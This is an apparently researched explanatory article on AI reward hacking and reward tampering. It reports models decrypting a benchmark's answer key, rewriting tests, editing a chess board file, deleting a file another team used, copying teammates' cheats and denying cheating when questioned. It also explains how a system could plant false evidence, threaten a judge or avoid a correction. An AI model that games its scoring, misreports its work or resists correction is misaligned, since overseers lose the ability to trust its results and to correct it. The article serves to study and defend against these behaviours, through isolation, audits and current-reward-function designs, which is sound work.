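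In two of BrowseComp's 1,266 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answer key. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* summarises the account of the two runs that Anthropic published in March 2026. In one run, the model first searched honestly, processing about 30 million tokens across sources in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it began to suspect that such an oddly specific question came from a test. It checked the question against known tests, identified BrowseComp, and found the encrypted answers along with the password, which was in public code. It confirmed the decrypted answer with an ordinary web search in one run and submitted it directly in the other.

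The model tried the same approach in 16 other tasks and failed, often because of ordinary obstacles such as file formats and login requirements. In four cases, it searched for the test instead of the answer and never gave a usable reply, which hurt its score.

Anthropic's improved detection software flagged eleven answers in the multi-agent test as unintended solutions. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, the model still answered eight correctly. Losing the other three lowered its score from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Anthropic also flagged eleven answers from a related model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only five were still correct on the second attempt, and the model's score fell from 82.62 to 82.07 percent.

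These numbers are too small to change anyone's view of how well the models search the web. The two decryptions matter more as evidence of what a capable system may do without anyone suggesting it. Anthropic doesn't regard them as an alignment failure, because nobody had told the model to restrict its search. That is fair, since the model's task was to find an answer and a published key contains it. Reading the key left the scorer unchanged, so these runs count as cheating rather than tampering. But the model still used a key that the designers had encrypted to keep models from using it.

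In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into another company's systems to get a benchmark's answers, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed.

### Models that rewrite their tests

In coding tasks, the scorer is often a program itself and sits close to the system it scores. In an early experiment, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious exploits, beginning with political flattery, and then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. The model did so in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14 percent), and in 7 of those it also changed tests that would have exposed the edit. A model without this training never edited its reward in 100,000 trials.

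More capable models did similar things without special training in exploits. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes leading models from several developers trying, often successfully, to raise their scores by changing tests or scoring code. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had tried to make its tasks robust to cheating.

In another 2025 experiment, Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's o3 edited the file that stored the board. It hacked the game in 88 percent of runs and won none by normal play. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36 percent of 123 runs. Honest play had almost no chance of winning, so even an unreliable hack was worth trying for a system that pursued only the win. The high rates therefore can't be applied to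 tasks that a model can do honestly.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) varied the difficulty of the honest task to see how much it matters. They trained two small language models on programming problems, with a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing every test. Each model could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, though nobody suggested doing so.

Both models went through the same three phases in five repetitions. During roughly the first ten training steps, in many answers the models tried to replace the tests, but their own code usually failed the new checks. They then returned to solving the problems and mostly got them wrong. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, and soon most answers replaced the checks with lines that printed a message and could not fail.

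The larger model kept solving easier problems honestly and never went back to rewriting the tests, while the smaller one still did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models returned to rewriting sooner. These results support the premise that tampering raises a system's score only when its honest answers earn less than full marks. They are also somewhat reassuring about systems that already answer well.

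Wu and Tang's models were the closest of these systems to pure question-answerers. Each received a problem and returned a piece of code, which software then ran with permission to change the tests. The models in the BrowseComp, METR and chess experiments could act before finishing, for example by running commands, and Denison and colleagues' model could edit files. An oracle that returns only a probability can't interfere with its scoring in either of these ways unless the software that reads the probability has a flaw. If it returns code, or text that another program interprets, it can have a way to interfere even without tools of its own.

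### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing the rates at which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds figures for more models:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
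|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates cover more than tampering with the scorer. Faisal explains that Gray Swan also counts an agent as cheating if it reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was using, which is a serious failure but didn't involve the scorer. The estimates are also imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true rate could easily be above or below that of several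 neighbours in the table. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large for chance to explain.

Cheating can be rare in one set of scenarios and common in another. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. When given no instructions about cheating, all but one of the models cheated, and 37.1 percent of passes involved cheating. The average pass rate was 41.5 percent, or 26.1 percent counting only honest passes. A strict prompt that listed prohibited behaviour and threatened automatic failure lowered the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and a prompt against cheating made four models cheat more.

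Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. The effect carried over to new problems with an empty record of past work. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on these problems, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

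All of these figures come from agents with tools or from systems that submit code to be run. They measure how often systems take opportunities that the designer of a narrow oracle might never give them. They are weak evidence of how often an oracle that can only output a number would interfere with its scoring, but good evidence that many current systems will exploit a flawed scorer if they can reach it.

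### What encryption stops

Encryption and digital signatures protect different parts of the scoring process. Encrypting an answer key prevents a system without the password from reading it. Encrypting a stored score hides the number, but a system that can write to the file might still replace a low encrypted score with an older, higher one. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature covers the score, the question and the date, the training software can reject invented scores and old ones copied from elsewhere.

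These measures work only if the system can't get the secret key. In the BrowseComp case, encryption kept the answers out of plain text on the web, which helps prevent models from finding them by accident. But the password was public, so encryption couldn't stop a model that deliberately looked for it. Keeping the password on a separate machine would have been a much stronger barrier.

Even perfect encryption protects only the steps that come after it. If a clerk enters "no" for a company that went bankrupt, the program computes a wrong score that still carries a valid signature. The same happens if a judge accepts a misleading answer. A system that can influence the clerk or the judge doesn't need to break the encryption.

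### What isolation stops

Isolation prevents the system from changing the scorer. Designers might run the tests on another machine, make the test files read-only or disconnect the system from the internet. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting a model's access to its tests is generally simpler than their method of correcting its training. In their coding task, restricting access would have prevented this form of tampering.

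The best measurements of simple isolation come from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with tools and deliberate opportunities to cheat. The models could skip checks, work out answers from nearby files or tamper with functions used in scoring. Simple changes to the environment cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7 percent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The models completed just as many tasks as before.

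Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. This fits Wu and Tang's finding that test rewriting increased when rewards for honest work were scarce. A low cheating rate on easy tasks may therefore reflect the ease of the tasks as much as the model's tendency not to tamper with scoring.

Isolation lowers an attempt's chance of success without reducing the reward for succeeding. For the forecaster that expects 0.79 from an honest answer, control of the record is still worth 0.21 per question. Suppose an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and isolation blocks seven out of every eight attempts that would have worked, leaving a 1.25 percent chance. Over 1,000 questions, that is still above the 0.4 percent at which an attempt becomes worthwhile. If the system maximizes only its score on the current question, an attempt wasn't worthwhile even before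 the isolation. Isolation is therefore most useful together with short episodes, because each measure makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

Designers also can't isolate a question-answering system completely, since the scorer has to receive the answer, even if it accepts only a two-decimal probability.

### What audits stop

An audit can examine either the scorer or the system's behaviour. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the scorer with BenchJack, which uses coding agents to look for flaws in a benchmark before anyone relies on it. The paper compiles a checklist of eight recurring kinds of flaw from past incidents. Designers can fix flaws that are found early, but such a checklist can miss new exploits.

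Audits of behaviour have given very different estimates of cheating. Kouremetis found it in 37.1 percent of passes, while two earlier audits of cybersecurity tests found it in 0.3 percent of logs and 3.4 percent of successful attempts. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the audits covered different models and counted different things. Still, the size of the difference makes a low count from a single audit hard to trust. Anthropic's corrections are another reason for doubt, since its improved detection software found cases that the original software had missed.

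Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared three ways to detect cheating on programming problems: keeping some tests secret, checking whether the model had edited the test files, and asking a language model to judge the model's work. The AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the secret tests added little. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, is more cautious about both human inspection and AI judges, and instead builds known exploits into the tasks so that software can reliably detect when a model uses one. This method doesn't count any other exploits the model uses.

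A model's written reasoning can help an auditor. In 72 percent of the episodes with cheating in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the model wrote an explicit rationale for it, often presenting it as legitimate problem-solving. Asking the model afterwards works less well. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

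Catching a cheat may not prevent further cheating. In Vaid's experiments, 34 percent of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Other agents may learn the method if an audit leaves rejected work where they can read it. Removing that work would be a sensible precaution, though agents that had already seen it would still know how to cheat.

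Developers can also use the results of an audit in training. Wu and Tang measured a pattern in their models' internal activity that was associated with taking shortcuts, and subtracted a penalty from the reward when the pattern was stronger than average. The penalty becomes part of the score, so a model could gain by weakening the pattern while still taking the shortcut. The threshold partly addresses this problem because weakening the pattern below average earns no bonus, but a model that could cheat without producing the pattern would still keep the full reward.

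## Scoring answers with the reward function in force today

Encryption, isolation and audits make a scorer harder to seize, but a system that gets past them still gets a higher score. Another remedy changes what the system maximises, so that it gains nothing by getting the scoring rule rewritten. Before choosing an answer, the system predicts what each candidate would lead to and judges those predictions by the reward function in force now, even if the answer would get that function replaced before anyone applied it. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues call this "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function.

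### Programs that can rewrite themselves

The idea comes from research on programs that can change their own code. According to Everitt and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, in a 2007 paper on Gödel machines. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that defines its rewards, once it has proved that the change will raise its expected total score. If the machine judged a change to its rewards by the new reward rule, a rule that gave full marks to everything would always look like an improvement. Schmidhuber solved this by having the machine judge its simulated future by the old rule.

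In a 2011 paper, Daniel Dewey proposed agents that apply a utility function, which measures how good an outcome is, to their whole history of actions and observations. Orseau and Ring (2011) used a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit to examine whether agents modelled on AIXI would choose to modify themselves to their own detriment. Their paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, is a companion to their paper on the delusion box.

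Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals, because a future self with the same goal is more likely to achieve it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when that argument holds. They compared three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Rule that judges the future | Rule it expects to follow later | Attitude to changing its own rule |
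|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in force then | Makes no difference to the result | Seeks a change |
| Ignorant | Today's | Today's | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Today's | The one in force then | Avoids harmful changes |

One example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. For the hedonistic agent, typing the command is optimal, however badly it plays afterwards. The realistic agent foresees that its future self would then be satisfied with any move and would lose more games, so it doesn't type the command. The ignorant agent doesn't foresee any effect on its later moves and might type the command by accident.

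The proof for realistic agents applies to every optimal policy, whereas an earlier result by Bill Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. But the proof assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it, and it does not cover changes outside the agent. The chess agent could still alter the chessboard program to make it report wins. The 2016 theorem therefore addresses only part of the concern raised in Yampolskiy (2014), *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, which surveyed the proposals of the time and concluded that wireheading remained unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain capacity, although many researchers disagreed.

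### The change in the objective

In the notation introduced earlier, S_t is the state of the world at time t and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that time. Let k be the present. The two objectives are

ordinary scoring: maximise the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over all later times t

current-reward-function scoring: maximise the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over all later times t

Only the subscript on Θ differs. Later states still count, so the system still plans ahead, but their scores all come from a single rule. That rule was already in place when the system made its choice, so the choice can't alter it.

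The algorithm needs a model that predicts the states each course of action would produce. An ordinary planner can use a model that predicts only its rewards, but a predicted reward depends on both the future state and the future reward function, and this method has to separate the two. The algorithm also needs a reward function it can apply to predicted states, including ones that never occur. It simulates each possible policy, scores every predicted state with today's reward function, and picks the policy with the highest total score. A program that computes squared error is easy to use this way because it accepts any forecast and any outcome, but a human judge is much harder to use because nobody can grade thousands of simulated years.

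Suppose the bankruptcy forecaster believes the company has a 0.7 chance of failing. The forecaster can answer with an honest 0.7 or with 0.075, which happens to trigger a bug that rewrites the grading rule to award 1 to everything. The second answer has an expected score of 0.79 − (0.075 − 0.7)², or 0.40, under today's rule.

| Answer | Expected score by the rule in force at grading | Expected score by today's rule |
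|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast of 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Forecast of 0.075 that rewrites the rule | 1.00 | 0.40 |

A system that maximises the score it will receive chooses the dishonest answer and gains 0.21. It would make the same choice whenever the bug has more than a 65 percent chance of working. A system that uses today's rule chooses the honest answer, which is ahead by 0.39. The bug's chance of working doesn't affect this choice, because today's rule gives the dishonest answer 0.40 even if the rewrite is certain to succeed.

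In this example, tampering requires a bad forecast, which lowers the score under today's rule. Suppose instead that an honest forecast of 0.7 followed by a stray line of text triggers the same bug. Today's rule gives the extra line no weight, so the answer scores 0.79 with or without it. The system gains nothing by tampering but, much like the ignorant chess agent, has no reason to avoid it. Designers could break the tie by adding a tiny penalty for extra text. The penalty would be part of today's rule, so the system would count it even if the rewrite later abolished it.

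### Planning for a new rule or ignoring it

A system that always follows the latest rule can undo its own work. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, an agent might move rocks into the goal area and then, after the user corrects its rule, clear them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency (TI) and describe two ways to handle it.

A TI-considering system, also called the realistic agent, predicts that its later choices will follow whatever reward function is in force then. It evaluates those choices by today's reward function, so it has an incentive to keep that function in place.

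A TI-ignoring system plans as if it will always follow today's rule, although if the rule changes, its later choices will follow the new one. It therefore has no incentive to change the rule or to prevent a change. This variant resembles the ignorant agent, whose indifference the 2016 paper treated as a hazard. By 2021, Everitt and colleagues were presenting much the same indifference as a way to build systems that people can correct. They took the idea from work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt.

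TI-considering and TI-ignoring systems respond differently to a planned correction. Suppose an oracle's rule counts a company as bankrupt once it announces bankruptcy, and the designers intend to count only court filings from now on. For each of the next 999 companies, the chance of an announcement is 0.7 and the chance of a filing is 0.5. After the correction the system will forecast 0.5, which scores an average of 0.75 under today's rule, compared with 0.79 for a forecast of 0.7. A TI-considering system therefore expects to lose 0.04 points per question, or about 40 points in total, which gives it a reason to argue against the correction or leave out examples that show why the designers need it. A TI-ignoring system plans as if it will go on forecasting 0.7, so it expects to lose nothing.

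The gridworld, where the two reward numbers initially favour rocks over diamonds, shows how badly protecting a rule can turn out. Everitt and colleagues describe how an optimal agent of each type behaves:

| Agent | What happens to the rule | What the agent gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the score it receives | The agent sets both numbers to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | The agent avoids the user and the number squares, so the rule stays wrong | Rocks |
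| TI-ignoring | The agent passes the user, who corrects the rule | Diamonds |

The TI-considering agent never changes the numbers, but it does the opposite of the intended task, and avoiding the user is a form of tampering.

The TI-ignoring agent succeeds partly because of where the user stands. It has no reason to avoid or seek out the user, so if the user were in a distant corner, it might collect rocks indefinitely. It also has no reason to protect a good rule, so if a number's square lay on its shortest route, it would walk across and flip the number.

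Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the variants depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. For an oracle whose designers expect to revise their definitions, the TI-ignoring variant looks better. It is also simpler to compute because it doesn't have to predict future reward functions. A TI-considering planner has to work backwards from its last decision, allowing for every reward function it might have by then.

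A system that protects today's rule can resist learning and exploration as well as corrections. The 2016 paper points out that a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns what to value will want to turn itself into one that has stopped learning. Designers also often make agents try random actions to learn more about their environment. These actions usually lower the expected score, so a realistic agent might stop itself from trying them.

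### Assumptions about the reward function

Everitt and colleagues show that a TI-ignoring system has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function if the function is private and state-based. A private function affects the world only through the system's own actions. With a state-based function, the reward for a given moment depends on the state of the world at that moment, whichever reward function is in force by then. For a TI-considering system, they also assume that the function is uninformative, meaning it contains no clues about how the world will develop. The system's only possible goal for the function is then to preserve it.

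Many oracles would break at least one of these assumptions:

| Assumption | An oracle with a public grading rule | An oracle whose judge reads its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Fails if people change their behaviour because of the rule | Fails if the judge's new standards also affect what the judge does outside grading |
| State-based | Holds if the rule names a fact, such as a court filing; fails if it defers to later rules | Fails if the score is whatever the judge will say |
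| Uninformative | Fails if amendments reveal what the designers know | Fails if changes in marking reveal what the judge has learned |

If the grading rule is public, even a TI-ignoring system can have a reason to seek a change to it. Suppose lenders watch the rule, and an amendment would alarm them enough to raise the company's chance of failing from 0.7 to 0.9. The outcome would then be easier to forecast, so the best expected score by today's formula would rise from 0.79 to 0.91. An answer that provokes the amendment therefore raises the system's expected score by 0.12, even though the system ignores any points the amended rule would award. Everitt and colleagues give a different example of the same failure, in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate.

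The third assumption matters when a rule change gives the system information. If an answer prompted the designers to rewrite their definition of bankruptcy, the new wording might reveal that they had heard about a private deal with creditors. A TI-considering system could use that information on later questions, so it might provoke a revision just to read it. A TI-ignoring system doesn't have this reason to provoke one, because it plans as if it will never see later rules.

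For human judges, the hardest assumption to satisfy is that the function is state-based. A judge's mark next year depends on the judge's standards at that time, which the system's answers may have shaped. To use today's standards, designers would need a copy that the system can apply to predicted results, such as a reward model trained on the judge's past marks and then frozen. Asking the judge to grade the predictions in advance would create a new problem, because the system also writes the predictions and could influence the judge through them.

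### Episodes of one question

If an episode consists of one question and one answer, the two variants behave identically. A TI-considering system gains from protecting today's rule only because the rule will guide its next choice, and this episode has no next choice. Both variants pick the answer that scores best by the rule in force when the question arrives. In the example of announcements and filings, neither has a reason to resist the correction.

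Both variants still differ from the ordinary system, which maximises the score it receives. A year may pass between a forecast and its grading, long enough for someone to change the rule. The forecast of 0.075 that leads to the rule being rewritten is worth 1.00 to the ordinary system and 0.40 to the variants. This difference disappears only if nothing the system says can change the rule before grading.

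A forecaster can also make many decisions while answering a single question, such as when it searches the web, runs code and reads files. The scoring rule could change between those decisions, which would give a TI-considering forecaster a reason to protect the rule until it had submitted its answer.

### Rules that refer to a later verdict

Scoring answers with today's reward function doesn't remove the incentive to tamper if that function refers to a later verdict. Suppose today's rule is "the score is whatever the judge will say". A system that applies this rule to every predicted future will still prefer futures in which it has talked the judge into a high mark. If the rule is instead "the score is the number in this register", meaning a particular location in the computer's memory, the system will prefer futures in which it has overwritten that number with a higher one.

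How much protection the method gives therefore depends on what today's rule looks at:

| What today's rule looks at | Does rewriting the rule pay? | Does changing the database pay? | Does overwriting the stored score pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the company went bankrupt | No | No | No |
| What the database says about the company | No | Yes | No |
| The score stored in memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |

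The first row assumes that the system's predictions distinguish what happens to the company from what is recorded about it. Such predictions are hard to build, and a rule about the real outcome is of little use without them.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same distinction with two chess programs. One has a utility function defined on the chessboard and tries to reach a winning position. The other maximises its reward signal, so it tries to make its sensors report the highest reward. The first has no reason to wirehead, because its utility function doesn't include the reward signal. But writing down a utility function that captures what people want is simple for chess and much harder for advice about a company.

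Conventional reinforcement learning falls in the last row of the table. In the terms of the 2016 paper on self-modification, such an agent's utility is the last reward it received. An agent that preserves this utility function therefore keeps its interest in its own reward readings. Ring and Orseau note that even a Gödel machine would use their delusion box, which falsifies what the agent observes without changing its scoring rule.

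### Poor rules

A system that judges every plan by today's rule also keeps that rule's mistakes. If a reward model overrates flattery, the system will choose flattering answers. If the reward model gives its highest scores to gibberish, like the one in the experiment described earlier, a planner that considers enough candidates may find the gibberish. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper that their designs do not solve the problem of specifying a good reward function. The 2016 paper says that safety against self-modification is little consolation if the original utility function is bad.

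A reward function can also go wrong while it is being learned. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how training on human feedback can reinforce biases such as brand promotion or political propaganda. A key cause is that biased answers can also have qualities people like. If the clearest and most useful answers also tend to praise one brand, people's preferences for those answers can train a reward model to give higher scores to praise for that brand. This can happen without anyone sabotaging the training data and without the language model detecting that it is in training. A system that later used this reward model as its current reward function would promote the brand, and a TI-considering system would also have an incentive to preserve the bias.

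The method also doesn't reverse changes that have already happened. If months of short, confident forecasts have gradually changed what a judge likes, a TI-ignoring system will follow the new standards because they are the ones in force today, even though it never aimed to change them. Designers who want to undo the change need an older record of what the judge valued, and they have to decide whether the old or new standards are better.

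### Training on received scores

Standard reinforcement learning doesn't score answers with the reward function in force today, because each training update uses the score the system actually received. Suppose a system gives eight answers to the same question, as in the training method described earlier, and each answer runs against its own copy of the grading program, so that tampering affects only the answer that does it. Seven answers are honest and score 0.79 on average. The eighth is the forecast of 0.075 that rewrites the rule, and it scores 1.00. The group's average is about 0.82, so the update reinforces the rewrite for scoring 0.18 above average, whether or not the system planned to tamper.

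Designers can correct this fault by saving a copy of the rule when the question goes out and using the copy to grade the answer. The eighth answer then scores 0.40 on average, which is 0.34 below the group's new average of 0.74, so the update works against the rewrite. Saving a copy is easy and worth doing when the rule is a short program that computes squared error, but it would be much harder with a human judge. The designers still need isolation, because the copy has to be somewhere the system can't write to.

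Grading with a saved rule controls which behaviour the training rewards, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained system plans by that rule. Bengio et al. argue that an AI with no chance to tamper during training may later reason about where its rewards came from and reinterpret them as products of the reward mechanism. They compare this to training a bear with fish, where the mechanism is the person handing over the fish. An AI that did so could behave very differently once it had a chance to seize the mechanism.

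Everitt and colleagues' analysis mainly concerns agents that learn and act in the same environment that computes their rewards. They expect many of the results to carry over in some form to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases, but leave the details to later work. Many forecasting systems learn in separate phases, from questions that someone has already settled.

### A practical test

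In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) report that none of the earlier work they cite had evaluated this method in practice. Their method, MCVL, uses an agent's current values to decide what the agent should learn from.

MCVL starts with a set of experiences that contain no reward hacking. The agent uses them to learn a reward model and a value function, which estimates the rewards still to come. After that, whenever a new experience brings a reward noticeably different from the reward model's prediction, MCVL makes two copies of the agent. It trains one with the new experience and one without it, usually for thousands of steps. It simulates how each copy would behave and scores both with the original agent's current estimates. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, MCVL discards the experience.

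One test uses a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid. The reward is correct at first, with +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock at every step, but a switch changes the observed reward for a rock to +10. An ordinary learning agent exploits the switch. MCVL rejects the experiences that would teach the agent to do this, because a copy of the agent trained on them pushes rocks, and the agent's current estimates give rocks a low value.

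Opryshko and colleagues ran ten trials on each of four grid tasks and three simulated robot tasks. MCVL performed about as well as agents trained directly on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited the flaws. In the simplest grid task, 300 steps of initial safe training were enough for every trial to succeed, but without any, MCVL did no better than an ordinary agent.

The researchers also tried something closer to plain current-reward-function scoring. They froze the reward model after the initial training, removed the checks and let the agent keep learning from the frozen model's scores. This matched the performance of agents trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in a task where the shortest route crosses a forbidden square and the agent is penalized only if a supervisor is present. There, the agent did worse than the worst agent trained on the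 true reward in nine of ten trials. In one trial with a simulated four-legged robot, the agent exploited errors in the frozen model until its predicted score was far above anything it could achieve, while its true performance collapsed. Both failures fit the theory, which offers no protection against a poor reward function.

MCVL resembles the TI-considering variant, since it rejects lessons that would lead to behaviour its present estimates rate poorly. This means it can also reject good lessons. Opryshko and colleagues warn that badly calibrated initial estimates can entrench bad preferences. Their rocks-and-diamonds test started with the right rule, so it didn't show what would happen if a user tried to correct an agent that began by preferring rocks.

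If the estimated value of each policy is within ε of its true value, MCVL provably rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε. In the oracle example, rewriting the rule lowers the expected score from 0.79 to 0.40, a loss that an evaluator with errors below 0.195 would always catch. To catch the loss of 0.04 in the example of announcements and filings, the errors would have to be below 0.02.

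In Opryshko and colleagues' experiments, small changes were also hard to detect because by the time the agent's behaviour changed, its value estimates and reward model already rated the new behaviour favourably. Comparing the agent before and after a single training step therefore didn't reliably prevent hacking. The checks also became less consistent when the researchers raised the number of supervisors shown in one task from one to ten, although this changed only how the task looked to the agent.

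None of these tests involved a question-answering system. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long with MCVL as without it, and the added computation would be far greater for a large language model, because the method would train two extra copies of it after every surprising score. Forecasting also produces many surprising scores without any tampering. An honest forecast of 0.7 scores 0.91 or 0.51 depending on what happens to the company, so a reward model without access to the outcome would trigger checks constantly.

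In the remaining grid task, the agent waters tomatoes and can step into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. MCVL prevented the agent from exploiting the bucket only when the researchers gave it a model that kept track of the real tomatoes.

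## Keeping false evidence out of the score

The bucket in the tomato task feeds false information to an otherwise sound scoring rule. A forecaster could do the same to a program that checks a news archive to see whether a company filed for bankruptcy. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance of a filing is 0.7, but plants a convincing report in the archive that the company avoided bankruptcy, and forecasts 0. The program records the answer as "no" and gives the forecast full marks. Judging the plan by the current reward function doesn't help if that function relies on the archive.

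Everitt and colleagues analyse four designs relevant to this problem in their paper on reward tampering. Two of them, history-based and belief-based rewards, protect the information that a finished scoring rule receives. The other two, direct learning and counterfactual reward functions, protect a scoring rule that the system is still learning from people.

### Scoring the whole record

A history-based reward function uses all of the system's past actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists for any task that some fixed, non-random policy can reliably do. The function can check the history to see whether the system has followed that policy, and reward the system until it departs from the policy. In the grid where the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera, such a function gives reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and then stops.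 The agent gets no reward for making the pictures, because that requires a different route.

A designer who could write such a function could more easily program the policy itself. A useful function would have to recognise a finished task however the system completed it, and still detect interference. For the forecaster, the program might read an activity log and award 0 if the forecaster had posted anything that the archive collects. That would catch the planted report, but it would miss an email that persuaded a journalist to write one, as well as reports that other people had falsified. The log of an oracle without tools contains only questions and answers, so the function would have to detect interference from the answers' text.

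A history-based function can't prevent its own replacement either. Once the system has replaced it, the old function no longer affects the score, so designers would still need to score plans with the function in use when the plans are made.

### Scoring what the system believes

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that an agent judge outcomes using a model built from its past observations. This is meant as an answer to the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Hibbard gives the example of Hibbard's own dogs, which are out of sight. Hibbard is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, based on a mental model built from past observations rather than on what Hibbard can currently see. Someone who cares about the dogs therefore has a reason to avoid delusions about them.

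The design has two steps. The system infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then computes its score from what the model implies about the environment. If the model is uncertain, the score is an average. With two possible outcomes,

score = P(filed | history) × score if filed + P(not filed | history) × score if not filed

Because the history shows that the system planted the report, the system treats the report as worthless evidence and still puts the chance of a filing at 0.7.

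| Plan | Expected score from the archive | Expected score from the system's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast 0.7 honestly | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Plant a false report and forecast 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Greater ability helps here, because a system that understands exactly what its false report does is less likely to believe it.

Designers have to write the scoring rule before the system has learned its model. Hibbard says this is easy for chess, where designers can program the model in advance, and impossible for an environment they know nothing about. The physical world falls between the two. Designers could describe the things they care about, such as a business and its debts, in text, images or tables, and the system would look for matching structures in the model it learns. If it finds none, it fails or keeps searching. Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples but offers no general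 proof.

Everitt and colleagues also point out that retraining can change how a predictive model represents its beliefs. A model might record 90 percent confidence in a filing as (0.9, 0.1) before retraining and as (0.1, 0.9) afterward. If the reward is based on the first number, it would then favour the opposite behaviour. A system that plans for such changes may try to prevent its predictive model from changing, which is a serious drawback in a forecaster that should keep learning. A system that ignores future changes when it plans doesn't have this incentive, as long as the reward function is fixed and the predictive model affects the world only through the system's actions.

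Even then, the reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly, or the system can gain by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. A belief also contains no more information than the history behind it, so a system whose sources are all false will believe something false.

### Learning from feedback that may be corrupt

Direct learning treats the reward function that the designers intended as an unknown fact and treats people's feedback as evidence about it. The system has no stored rule to overwrite, at least in concept. It updates its estimate by Bayes' rule:

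P(intended rule | feedback) ∝ P(intended rule) × P(feedback | intended rule, the system's actions)

Suppose an oracle thinks its designers are equally likely to count announcements of bankruptcy or only court filings. A judge approves an answer that counted an announcement. If a sincere judge would approve such an answer 90 percent of the time when announcements count and 20 percent of the time when they don't, the approval raises the probability that announcements count from 50 to 82 percent. Now suppose the answer contained a threat, and a threatened judge would approve anything. The approval is then no evidence of what the designers count, and an oracle that understood this would leave the probability at 50 percent.

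The result depends on the last term in the formula, which describes how feedback arises. The system never observes the intended rule, so it can't learn from experience how feedback depends on that rule, and the designers have to specify the relationship. One proposal assumes that people act more or less rationally in pursuit of the intended task. Everitt and colleagues object that this doesn't describe feedback the system has corrupted. An oracle built on that assumption would treat the threatened judge's approval as sincere and move to 82 percent. An oracle could also make the opposite mistake and ignore a sincere correction because it wrongly judged the correction to be uninformative.

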